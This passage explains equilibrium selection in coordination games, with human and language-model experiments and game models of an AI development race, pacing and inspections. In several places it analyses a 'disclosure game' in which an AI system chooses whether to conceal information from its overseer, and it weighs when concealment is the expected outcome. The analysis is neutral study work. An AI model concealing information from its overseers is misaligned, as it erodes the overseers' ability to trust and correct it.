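Keser and Vogt (2000), in *Why do experimental subjects choose an equilibrium*, used a two-by-two game in which payoff dominance and risk dominance select the same equilibrium, but only half of the subjects chose the action that belongs to it. Both criteria have trouble explaining this result, and giving one priority over the other doesn't help because they agree. Keser and Vogt propose a modified version of risk dominance instead.

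### Does private information select an equilibrium?

The global-games argument predicts a single cutoff between cooperating and playing safe only if players observe the payoffs with slight private errors. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested this in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* by having groups of 15 people repeatedly choose between a fixed payment and a risky option that paid only if enough of them chose it. A random number determined how much the risky option paid and how many people it needed. In some sessions everyone saw this number, and in others each person saw a private, slightly inaccurate reading of it.

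People behaved only a little differently in the two kinds of session. They used cutoffs in both, and the researchers could predict these cutoffs about equally well. When everyone saw the number, people were somewhat more willing to take the risk than the global-games cutoff implies, which brought them closer to the payoff-dominant equilibrium. When people had private readings, their cutoffs were closer to the global-games one. Changes in the payoffs moved the cutoffs in the direction the theory predicts.

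Global games therefore seem to give a reasonable estimate of how behaviour changes with payoffs, even when the theory's assumption about private information is false. Whether information was private or public affected participants' behaviour much less than the distinction's importance in the proof would suggest.

### Language models with the disclosure game's payoffs

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. One was a stag hunt with exactly the disclosure game's payoffs. A riskier version gave players 5 each if both cooperated and 3 each if both played safe, and if only one cooperated, that player got 0 and the other got 4. Cooperating in this version is better when

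5p > 4p + 3(1 − p),

so the threshold is 3/4.

The prompts described the payoffs in sentences, listed all earlier rounds and gave the total number of rounds. They labeled the actions with neutral pairs of letters, such as J and F, and varied their order. Sixteen models, including GPT-5 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played against each other and against copies of themselves. Nine others, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only against simple programs, such as one that always chose the same option.

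Affonso reports that the players' choices matched in 62 to 85 per cent of rounds, depending on the model. We cannot infer from this which equilibrium they played, because two models match in every round whether both always cooperate or both always play safe. The figure is also an average over six games, including matching pennies, in which equilibrium play produces a match only half the time. When a model faces a program with a fixed choice, it only has to respond to that choice, so after the first few rounds there is no equilibrium left to select. Affonso has published the choices from each round, so other researchers could calculate how often the sixteen models reached each equilibrium.

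The study is more informative about ten "cooperation" games, most of which are prisoner's dilemmas or public goods games (in which each player can benefit from the others' contributions without making any). Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. These two models faced different opponents, which may explain part of the gap. But GPT-5.3 played against the same kinds of programs as Claude Opus 4.6 and cooperated only 23 per cent of the time.

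Some models also cooperated when they could no longer gain from it. In the last round of games whose length was known, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to zero from 54 per cent in the round before. A model that cooperates in the last round may fail to recognise that defecting would score more, or it may have aims other than its score. If it has other aims, the numbers in the prompt are not its payoffs in the game-theoretic sense, so we can't work out what it should do from the prompt alone.

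### Groups of language models without messages

Other researchers have tested groups of models in stag hunts where cooperation succeeds only if everyone cooperates. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) used four players. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) reused that game and gives its payoffs as 10 each if everyone cooperates, 3 for playing safe whatever the others do, and 0 for cooperating when anyone else plays safe. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) used ten players and raised the payoff for full cooperation to 20 and the payoff for playing safe to 12.

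Suppose a player thinks that each of the others will cooperate with probability p, independently of the rest. With four players, cooperating is better when

10p³ > 3, so p > 0.3^(1/3) ≈ 0.67.

With ten players, it is better when

20p⁹ > 12, so p > 0.6^(1/9) ≈ 0.94.

The four-player game thus requires about as much confidence in each player as the disclosure game does, and the ten-player game requires far more.

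In Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment, groups of four different models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) never cooperated without messages. This outcome is an equilibrium because playing safe is the best response when no one else cooperates. GPT-4o and o1-preview didn't cooperate without messages either. When a group instead consisted of two pairs of models, with each pair from the same family, the cooperation rate was 52 per cent.

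These groups cooperated 52 per cent of the time and earned 17.9 in total on average, so the players' choices must have been strongly correlated, with some groups cooperating and others playing safe. If the players had chosen independently at that rate, the other three would all have cooperated only 14 per cent of the time, and a cooperator would have earned 1.4 per round on average, compared with 3 for playing safe. Full cooperation earned 30 in total at 10 per round, which implies three rounds, and over three rounds independent choices would have earned only about 6.5. If the other three players always make the same choice as each other, cooperating earns more on average than playing safe when the probability that they cooperate is above 0.3. Models that expect to think alike therefore need much less confidence in the others' cooperation than models that expect independent choices.

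Correlation also matters in the ten-player experiment, where all the players were copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In the baseline condition, each player saw only its own history and how many players had played safe in the previous round. Ilami and Heydari describe the result as near-optimal coordination. The groups' total earnings over 20 rounds, discounted by 5 per cent per round, averaged 2,082. Constant cooperation would have earned about 2,566 and constant safe play about 1,540. Cooperation therefore succeeded in between 53 and 80 per cent of rounds, with early rounds counting more. The exact figure depends on how many players chose the safe action when the group failed. We can't tell from the average whether most groups succeeded some of the time or some groups succeeded nearly all of the time.

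Either way, models cooperated far more in the ten-player game than the four different models did in the four-player game, even though the four-player game has the lower belief threshold. One likely reason is the prompt, which told each player that when the group coordinates on Stag, "everyone earns far more than by hunting Hare". It also said that at least ten agents must choose Stag, but not that there were only ten agents. A model that imagined a larger group would not have known that a single refusal would ruin the hunt, so the threshold of 0.94 may not apply to the game it thought it was playing.

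### What messages change

Madmoun and Lahlou then let each player broadcast one word before choosing. Cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 per cent among the four different models and from 52 to 100 per cent in the groups made up of pairs.

Messages are unusually credible under these payoffs because the safe action yields 3 whatever the others do. A player who intends to choose it gains nothing by a false promise, so Aumann's objection to promises doesn't apply in this game. Because the objection does apply to the disclosure game, the near-perfect cooperation here is weak evidence about what promises would achieve in that game.

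Messages can also lower players' earnings. Madmoun and Lahlou tried them in a public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. Contributions rose from 48 to 71 per cent, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128. The researchers attribute the fall to players who announced cooperation becoming targets for exploitation and punishment.

El Mir and colleagues repeated the four-player experiment with messages over five rounds. With no adversary, 98 per cent of choices were cooperative in the first round, falling to 85 per cent by the fifth. All four players cooperated in 77 per cent of rounds. Cooperation remained well above the threshold of 0.67, so the models that stopped cooperating were generally worse off for it.

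The researchers then made one player say "stag" every time but always play safe. Cooperating now earned the others nothing, and their cooperation rate fell from 98 to 43 per cent after one round. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to the safe action for good, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying to cooperate. The models that switched earned 2.42 per round and the others 0.45. The others persisted even after repeated failures, though persistence might make sense for a player who hopes to restore cooperation. The behaviour of a single model also varied with group size. GPT-4o always switched for good in the four-player groups, but did so in fewer than half of the trials with five or six players.

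In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested groups of identical models, including GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, in games where players chose one after another and saw the earlier choices. Players who cooperated got 4 if enough players did so and 0 otherwise, and players who played safe got 2. Only the two-player games included a baseline in which the software didn't reverse anyone's choice. In a single round of this baseline, subgame perfection selects cooperation, as it does in the disclosure game when the overseer moves first.

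In the main five-player game, success required three cooperators. The software secretly reversed some players' choices, and the other players saw the reversed versions. The models' original choices would have met the requirement in 97 per cent of rounds when one player's choices were reversed, and in 78 per cent when four players' choices were. Cooperation is relatively easy to justify in this game, since it is the better choice if each other player cooperates with a probability above about 0.39. The models' choices broadly agreed with a rule that estimates this probability from the visible choices and compares it with the threshold. But as the researchers point out, this agreement doesn't show that the models calculate anything like this. A model that copied the majority would often choose the same action.

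### Which criterion predicts best?

The belief threshold is the best single guide, of those considered here, to which equilibrium people play, as long as we treat it as a matter of degree and take the size of the group into account. It explains why pairs and large groups differ so much in the minimum-effort game, and it fits the stag-hunt data better than a yes-or-no test of risk dominance. It can't explain the differences among Battalio and colleagues' three games, because all three have the same threshold. To explain those, we also need to know how variable each action's payoff is and how strongly people respond to past play.

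Payoff dominance predicts play well for fixed pairs and for groups of models that can talk, but poorly for large groups of people. Risk dominance correctly predicts where play tends to drift in games with high thresholds, but it doesn't predict how far or how fast.

The human evidence gives some reason to expect concealment in the disclosure game. The threshold of 2/3 is fairly high, and playing safe always yields 2 or 3, while cooperating can yield 0. But a long relationship between one AI system and one overseer resembles the fixed pairs more than the randomly matched groups, and fixed pairs often reached the better equilibrium. The prediction of concealment also assumes the AI system behaves like a person, which the experiments on language models don't support.

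None of these criteria reliably predicts the language models' choices. Four different models played safe at a threshold of 0.67, while copies of a small model mostly succeeded at a nominal threshold of 0.94. The experiments differ in their models, prompts, number of rounds and feedback, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference in results.

### Are the models solving the game?

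A language model might cooperate in a stag hunt because it has compared the expected payoffs, because it identifies the game and reproduces what textbooks say about it, or because the prompt makes cooperation sound like the right answer.

El Mir and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that wording matters. In one condition, all four players saw every message. They all cooperated in 70 per cent of rounds when the prompt described who could see what, and in every round when the researchers removed this description and the number of players from the prompt. The difference was larger when each player saw messages from only two neighbours. All four cooperated in 5 per cent of rounds when they were told about this restriction, and in every round when they weren't. The researchers suggest that mentioning the restriction led the models to treat players they couldn't hear from as a risk. Removing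 the number of players may have contributed too, because the models could no longer tell that anyone was missing.

Madmoun and Lahlou found a related effect when they gave models written lessons from earlier games before the public goods game with punishment. Models that read lessons about the failure of cooperation earned 154 on average. Models that played the same sequence of games but read neutral advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned 251, so the text of the lessons seems to have caused the difference.

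Neutral labels, like those Affonso used, prevent a model from reacting to the words "stag" and "hare", but it could still recognise the payoffs, since 4, 3, 2 and 0 are common textbook numbers. Multiplying each payoff by 7 and adding 11 gives 39, 32, 25 and 11, which look unfamiliar but leave the threshold and both equilibria unchanged. A model that solves the game should play the same way with either set of numbers. Rankin and colleagues (2000) used a similar control with people, giving them a series of stag hunts with changing labels and slightly different payoffs. They reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium more often than people did in experiments that repeated the same game.

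The opposite control keeps the story but changes the strategic problem. If the payoff for playing safe against a cooperator in the disclosure game were 5 instead of 3, the safe action would be dominant. A model that still cooperated would either be relying on recall, because the text described a stag hunt, or be giving weight to something other than its own score.

Researchers can also remove the need to guess what the other player will do by telling a model that its partner is a program that cooperates at random, with probability 0.6 in one trial and 0.7 in another. With the disclosure game's payoffs, a model that maximises its expected score plays safe in the 0.6 trial and cooperates in the 0.7 trial. If the model passes this test but its choices against other models still vary with the wording, the wording is probably changing its beliefs about what those models will do. Asking the model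 for those beliefs in separate trials would help to check this, since asking just before it chooses might affect the choice.

Sensitivity to wording isn't always a mistake, however. Even a model that calculates perfectly can't predict the other players from the payoffs alone. If every player receives the same prompt and knows this, a sentence in praise of cooperation works like a public announcement, and following it can be a best response. The same model could reasonably ignore the sentence if it had reason to think no other player had seen it.

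## Do AI developers have an incentive to race?

In 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development while the industry kept releasing more capable systems. A common explanation is that every developer has an incentive to race, meaning to improve its systems as fast as it can even though this makes them somewhat less safe. This could mean that racing is dominant, so that it is a developer's best choice whatever its rivals do, or only that it is best when rivals race. The two invented games below illustrate the difference. In each, two developers choose whether to slow down or race, and the row developer's payoff is listed first.

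| | Game A: rival slows | Game A: rival races | Game B: rival slows | Game B: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 5, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game A is a prisoner's dilemma, so racing is the dominant strategy and both developers race. Game B has the payoffs of the disclosure game, so it has one equilibrium in which both developers slow down and another in which both race, and the belief threshold is 2/3.

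The games differ only in the payoff from racing alone, which is 5 in game A and 3 in game B. Slowing down together pays 4 in both, so racing alone is better than that only in game A. In both games, a developer whose rival races gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. The common claim that slowing down alone leaves a developer worse off is therefore true in both games, and is no reason to think that racing is dominant.

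### The case that racing is dominant

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a common objection to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The objection is that racing is the dominant strategy for the United States because it would fall behind if it stopped while China continued. But this reason covers only the case in which China continues. Racing is dominant only if the United States would also prefer to race if China stopped.

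*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) provides stronger support for the argument that AI developers have an incentive to race. A sudden leap in capability could put one company years ahead, and that lead might be worth even more if its rivals had slowed down. Much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people, and a company can't pay more in damages than it has. Such a company might well prefer racing alone to slowing down together, even if it agreed that the race was dangerous for everyone.

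Researchers disagree about which game to use. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) models AI governance as a problem in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, and cites Robert Jervis's 1978 work on the security dilemma between states. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also cite 1978 work by Jervis, but for a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Choosing one of these games means assuming its payoffs, so the choice isn't evidence that developers face those payoffs.

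### How much safety would a racing team give up?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives the incentive to cut corners on safety from a model. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 1 − e if another team's system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.

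Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting another team win, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because its own safety level matters only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

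s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the teams choose full safety instead.

With two teams and μ = e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is also 1/2. Full safety is dominated, since a level of 0.9 does better whatever the other team chooses. How much further a team should cut safety depends on the other team. The best level is about 0.82 against a team that takes every precaution and 1/3 against one that takes none. Each team therefore has an incentive to cut some corners whatever the other does, but it has an incentive to halve its safety only at the equilibrium. If e, the enmity between the teams, fell to 1/2, both would choose full safety.

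Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can make the race more dangerous. If each team in this example learns its own capability before choosing, the chance of disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because weak teams compensate by taking more risk.

### How much trust does slowing down need?

Askell and colleagues use a general payoff table instead of a particular race. Let a developer get a if both slow down, b if it slows down alone, c if it races alone and d if both race. If it thinks the other will slow down with probability p, slowing down is better when

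pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

When racing is the best response to a racing rival and a is greater than c, as in the disclosure game, this condition holds only once the developer's belief p passes a threshold. If c is greater than a, no value of p satisfies it. More trust can therefore make a developer slow down in game B. In game A, even a developer with complete trust in its rival would still race, because it would get 5 from racing and 4 from slowing down.

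Askell and colleagues' definition of a collective action problem covers both games. An older definition required that each party do better by defecting "regardless of what others do". Theirs requires that each party do better by defecting given what it expects others to do, so game B also counts when trust is too low.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is like game B. They accept, as supporters of racing usually do, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that, on these premises, a race could provoke a pre-emptive attack, produce a system that nobody can control, or give a few people enough power to end democracy at home, so each state would prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

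In their illustrative table, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the cooperator gets 0. (This assumes the column player's payoff is listed first. The usual order would make cooperation dominant, which contradicts their text.) A state that deviates alone loses 8 when both would otherwise cooperate and 1 when both would otherwise defect. It should therefore cooperate if it thinks the other state's chance of cooperating is above 1/9, even if it thinks the other will probably defect. They conclude that inspections could be enough even if they are far from perfect.

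However, in another of their examples, restraint requires much more trust. The United States puts the risk of losing control of its own system at 10 per cent. It sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and considers that outcome as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build. This assumes that winning has no value beyond survival. If the United States thought the benefits of superintelligence justified a 10 per cent risk, it would build even if it were certain that China would not, and racing would be its dominant strategy.

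### How large must the risk be?

In a preprint, Roussel and colleagues explicitly model the size of the potential loss. They assume that a state that pauses is completely safe, while racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. A safe win has a payoff of 1 and a catastrophe has a payoff of −C, where C may be more than 1.

In a simplified version of their model, C determines which of the two games the states play. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races alone is sure to finish first. Racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing together gives each state an even chance of a safe win later, worth 0.5. Pausing together is better when C is above 0.35/0.15, or about 2.3. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the cutoff would fall to about 1.3.

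The full model also allows one state to be ahead and the technology to be uncertain. Each state has one threshold for pausing if its rival pauses and another for pausing if its rival races. Depending on C and the gap between the states, the only stable outcome may be that both race or that both pause, or both outcomes may be stable. The leader may also pause while the state behind races, because only the state behind thinks the chance of overtaking is worth the risk. In that case, the claim that developers have an incentive to race is true only of the state behind.

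A high enough risk can also create two equilibria in a game where racing looks dominant in each round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experimental race in which a company earns more in every round by developing unsafely, whatever the other company does, but also raises its risk of losing everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares always playing safe with always playing unsafe in such a race. The table shows a company's expected payoffs at two levels of risk for an always-unsafe company.

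| | 40% risk | 60% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe alone | 73 | 49 |
| Both unsafe | 41 | 27 |
| Safe alone | 5 | 5 |

At a 40 per cent risk, the race resembles game A. At 60 per cent, it resembles game B, with a belief threshold of about 0.68. When the risk is between about 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, it is an equilibrium for both companies to play safe, and also for both to play unsafe. Above that range, the only equilibrium is for both to play safe.

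### When developers can respond to each other

In games A and B, a developer chooses once and can't react to its rival's choice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate g, below the firms' maximum speed of 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster may occur that would end both firms' profits. A firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. Firms discount the future at rate r.

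If the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant λ, two firms that start level at the threshold and always race each get

1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

per unit of initial profit. If both keep pace with safety, each gets 1/(r − g(α − β)). With one of the paper's sets of numbers (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2), pacing is worth 0.4 and racing 1/(2 + λ). Below a λ of 0.5, racing pays better and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1, racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races.

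When λ is 0.9, there are two equilibria, with pacing worth 0.4 and racing worth about 0.345. Fudenberg and Koh prove, under fairly general conditions, that firms can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both prefer it to racing together. The payoff from racing alone no longer decides the outcome, because if one firm speeds up, the other will soon do the same.

Whether an AI developer gains by secretly racing depends on how soon its rival finds out. AI companies can hide what they have built until they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to earn money. With λ = 0.9, a firm that secretly races gets about 0.345 if its rival notices at once and 0.417 if the rival never does, compared with 0.4 for honest pacing. Pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time. After a delay of that length, the cheating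 firm's profits would be about 84 per cent higher than if it had kept pace.

Transparency therefore helps here, whereas it increased the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*. Teams in that model choose only once, so learning about capabilities can change how much risk they take but can't help them punish cheating. Real developers can react, but perhaps not in time if progress is very sudden. Even without any delay, racing by both firms remains an equilibrium when λ is 0.9, so monitoring makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee that firms will choose it.

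The model probably understates the case for pacing in one respect, since its firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. But it also assumes both firms agree on the risk. If one of them thinks λ is 0.3, it will prefer racing together to pacing together, even if its rival thinks the risk is higher.

### What the events of 2026 show

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier AI development so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

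Others were less willing. *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese edition of a UA.News article, reports that President Trump was sceptical of calls to slow down and that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed with them. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI division, said that society must not be handed over to AI, but we can't infer from this whether Meta would slow down if its rivals did.

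Support for a joint slowdown is consistent with both games, since slowing down together gives 4 and racing together gives 2 in each. A developer that planned to race would gain if its rivals slowed down, so it too has a reason to praise restraint. The July statement, by contrast, came from employees. It shows that many of them wanted coordination, but their employers may not share that preference.

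Continued racing doesn't tell us which game developers are in either. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as in the previous year. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because racing is the best response to racing rivals in both game A and game B.

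On 30 November, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage of building a language model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the delay was at least six weeks, smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on security. The delay is better evidence than a statement because Anthropic gave up time in the race to make it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

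Neither table predicts that a developer will slow down while its rivals race. One possible reason to do so anyway is that a short, partial delay loses a developer much less than the 2 in the tables and improves security. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests another, that racing to build ever larger models may not be a good way to win over investors. If a slower pace is more profitable even when rivals race, slowing down is dominant and neither table is right. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day the delay was announced, but a broker also began recommending them and MSCI added them to an index that day, so we can't tell what investors thought of the delay.

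The delay could also be a step towards pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is ahead may pause while the firm behind races to catch up, and both then slow down. If a rival keeps racing for a few months, the firms might therefore end up in either equilibrium.

OpenAI argued that without common safety rules, careful companies would lose to reckless ones. Amodei said that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. Both remarks are about what happens if some rivals keep racing, a case in which both games predict the same behavior. To tell the games apart, we would need to see what a developer does when it is confident that its rivals have slowed down, and none of these events shows that. If the developer sped up, that would be strong evidence for game A.

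Even a clean test would reveal payoffs only as the developer sees them. Those payoffs already include the developer's estimate of the risk, so evidence that a disaster is more likely could turn game A into game B without any change in the law or the market. The developer's beliefs about its rivals are separate from the payoffs and can change which equilibrium of game B it plays.

### Penalties and inspections

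If game A is right, assurances will fail, because a developer that knows its rival has slowed down still gains by racing, so somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would bring the payoff from racing alone below 4 and give game A two equilibria. Only a penalty of more than 2 would also make slowing down the better choice against a rival that races.

If game B is the right model, inspections without any penalty may be enough. Suppose a developer starts out thinking its rival is as likely as not to have slowed down. An inspector always clears a rival that has slowed down, and clears one that hasn't with probability m. After a clean report, the developer's confidence that its rival has slowed down is 1/(1 + m). This is above the 2/3 it needs as long as m is below 1/2, so the inspector could miss almost half of all violations. If the developer needed 90 per cent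 confidence, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, the inspector could miss at most one violation in nine. The rival needs similar reassurance, and each must expect the other to act on it.

More developers make this harder. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two players but notes that the real race may include private companies and smaller states. If game B had five developers and slowing down was better than racing only when all five did it, each would need to be about 90 per cent sure that each of the other four would slow down, assuming that they choose independently.

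Amodei's second essay on pacing, published with the delay, includes proposals of both kinds. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists evaluators with employee-like access inside companies and a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. The evaluators could shorten the time it takes rivals to learn of secret progress, and the speed limit could change the payoffs if the penalties were large enough. Askell and colleagues note that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but one that solves a stag hunt may not solve a prisoner's dilemma. Changing the payoffs is therefore safer for a government that doesn't know which game it faces, though it may be harder to achieve.

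Companies might still need the government's help in game B, because an agreement between competitors to slow down could look like a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

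## What can be concluded without choosing an equilibrium?

A government that can't tell which equilibrium AI developers will reach may still have to choose a policy. Some conclusions hold in every equilibrium, so the government doesn't always need to predict which one will occur. If those conclusions aren't enough, it may be able to change the game so that only one equilibrium remains.

### What the equilibria have in common

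The safest conclusions come from dominance, since a player with a dominant strategy does best to use it whatever it expects the others to do. We can sometimes conclude more by repeatedly eliminating strategies that are never a best response. Van Damme explains that a theory of rational play might have several recommended strategies for each player instead of one. If players who know the theory would still follow it, all the recommended strategies must survive this elimination. But in the disclosure game, all four actions survive it.

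Equilibria can also share a property even though the players act differently in each. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) describes two users who each choose a fast or a slow service provider. A user alone on the fast provider gets 6, a user alone on the slow one gets 4, and sharing a provider halves these payoffs. There are two pure equilibria. In both, the users choose different providers and get 10 in total, but we can't tell from the payoffs which user gets the fast one.

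This conclusion holds only for pure equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, each user picks the fast provider with probability 4/5, so they share a provider 68 per cent of the time and get only 7.2 in total on average.

In the disclosure game, each player gets at least 2 in every equilibrium, because its safe action always gives it at least 2. But a claim that is true in every equilibrium may be false when the players fail to reach one. For example, an AI system that discloses to a strict overseer gets 0.

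### Best and worst cases

Computer scientists often summarise a game's equilibria with two ratios. The price of anarchy is the highest total payoff any combination of strategies could give, divided by the total payoff in the worst equilibrium. The price of stability is the same number divided by the total payoff in the best equilibrium.

The highest total payoff in the disclosure game is 8, and equilibrium totals range from 4 to 8, so the price of anarchy is 2 and the price of stability is 1. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, both ratios are 3. Good advice could help players of the disclosure game reach the equilibrium with the highest total, but it can't help players of the dilemma unless something else changes, because their only equilibrium is mutual defection.

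Computing these ratios requires adding different players' payoffs on a common scale, and the result depends on where that scale's zero is set. Adding 10 to every payoff in the disclosure game changes no best response, but it lowers the price of anarchy from 2 to 28/24, or about 1.17. The ratios are more meaningful for quantities with a natural zero, such as travel time. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that if delays on each road rise linearly with traffic, drivers who each choose their own fastest route spend at most a third more time travelling, on average, than under the best possible plan. A planner can use this bound without knowing which routes the drivers will choose.

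### Estimating payoffs without a selection rule

Economists often work backwards, trying to infer payoffs from what players did, but the same payoffs could have led to different behaviour. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls a model incomplete if it allows more than one outcome in some circumstances, and notes that economists had made simplifying assumptions to avoid this.

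An example shows how to do without such assumptions. Suppose we have records from many organisations that each play a version of the disclosure game. As in the global-games example, each player gets a bonus b for taking their cooperative action, and both pure equilibria exist only when b is between −1 and 2. The players know b, but the analyst knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere within 2.5 of some average m.

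Suppose the AI systems disclosed in 70 per cent of cases. If players always reach the concealment equilibrium when both exist, disclosure requires b to be above 2, which has probability (m + 0.5)/5. This equals 0.7 when m is 3. If they always reach the disclosure equilibrium instead, the probability of disclosure is (m + 3.5)/5, which equals 0.7 when m is 0. Other ways of selecting an equilibrium give values of m in between, so we can conclude from the records that m is between 0 and 3.

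Economists call this partial identification, because the data narrow the possible values without singling one out. From the same data, an analyst who assumed risk dominance would report that m is exactly 1.5, and one who assumed payoff dominance would report 0. The extra precision would come entirely from their assumptions.

*Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets* (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2009) applied this approach to 2,742 routes between US airports, using 2001 data. Airlines resemble the users choosing a service provider, since a route may be profitable for either of two airlines but not for both. Earlier researchers dealt with this by predicting only the number of firms in a market, which is the same in every equilibrium if the firms affect each other in similar ways. But a route might support either one large airline or two small ones, in which case the number of firms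 also depends on the equilibrium.

Ciliberto and Tamer assumed that the airlines were in a pure equilibrium on each route, but did not assume which one. They simulated the game many times for each set of possible payoffs. The share of simulations in which the only equilibrium was for a particular group of airlines to serve the route gave a lower bound on how often that group should serve it. The share in which this was one of the equilibria gave an upper bound. They looked for payoffs whose bounds fitted the data. In one version of their estimates, 92 per cent of routes had multiple equilibria that differed in which airlines served the route, and 35 per cent had equilibria that differed in how many did.

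The probability that nobody serves a route doesn't depend on which equilibrium is selected. In the estimated model, each airline's entry lowers its rivals' profits. If no airline could make a profit on a route even without rivals, the route is empty in every equilibrium. If at least one could, at least one airline serves the route in every equilibrium.

The Wright Amendment was a law that restricted competition on routes from Dallas Love Field airport. Without choosing an equilibrium, Ciliberto and Tamer estimated that repealing it would reduce the share of routes without service, among 93 such routes, by 62 to 65 percentage points. Their prediction of who would serve the new routes was less precise. They reported only that Southwest might serve as many as 47 per cent of them.

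Two other versions of the model widened the range for routes without service to 57–74 points, so the choice of model mattered more than the uncertainty within each version. Ciliberto and Tamer also worried that these large effects might be overestimated. After the law was partly repealed in 2006, Southwest began offering one-stop or connecting service from Love Field to 43 cities outside the area the law had allowed. The new service supports the direction of their prediction but doesn't test its size.

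### When actions reinforce one another

We can say more about games in which a higher action by one player makes a higher action more worthwhile for the others. Economists call these games supermodular and the players' actions strategic complements. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) lists arms races, bank runs and the adoption of new technology among its examples.

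"Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities" (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) proves that such games have a highest and a lowest equilibrium, and that every strategy that survives the repeated elimination of dominated strategies lies between them. All other equilibria, including mixed ones, therefore lie within these bounds. Under a wide class of learning rules, players who learn from experience also end up within them, wherever they start.

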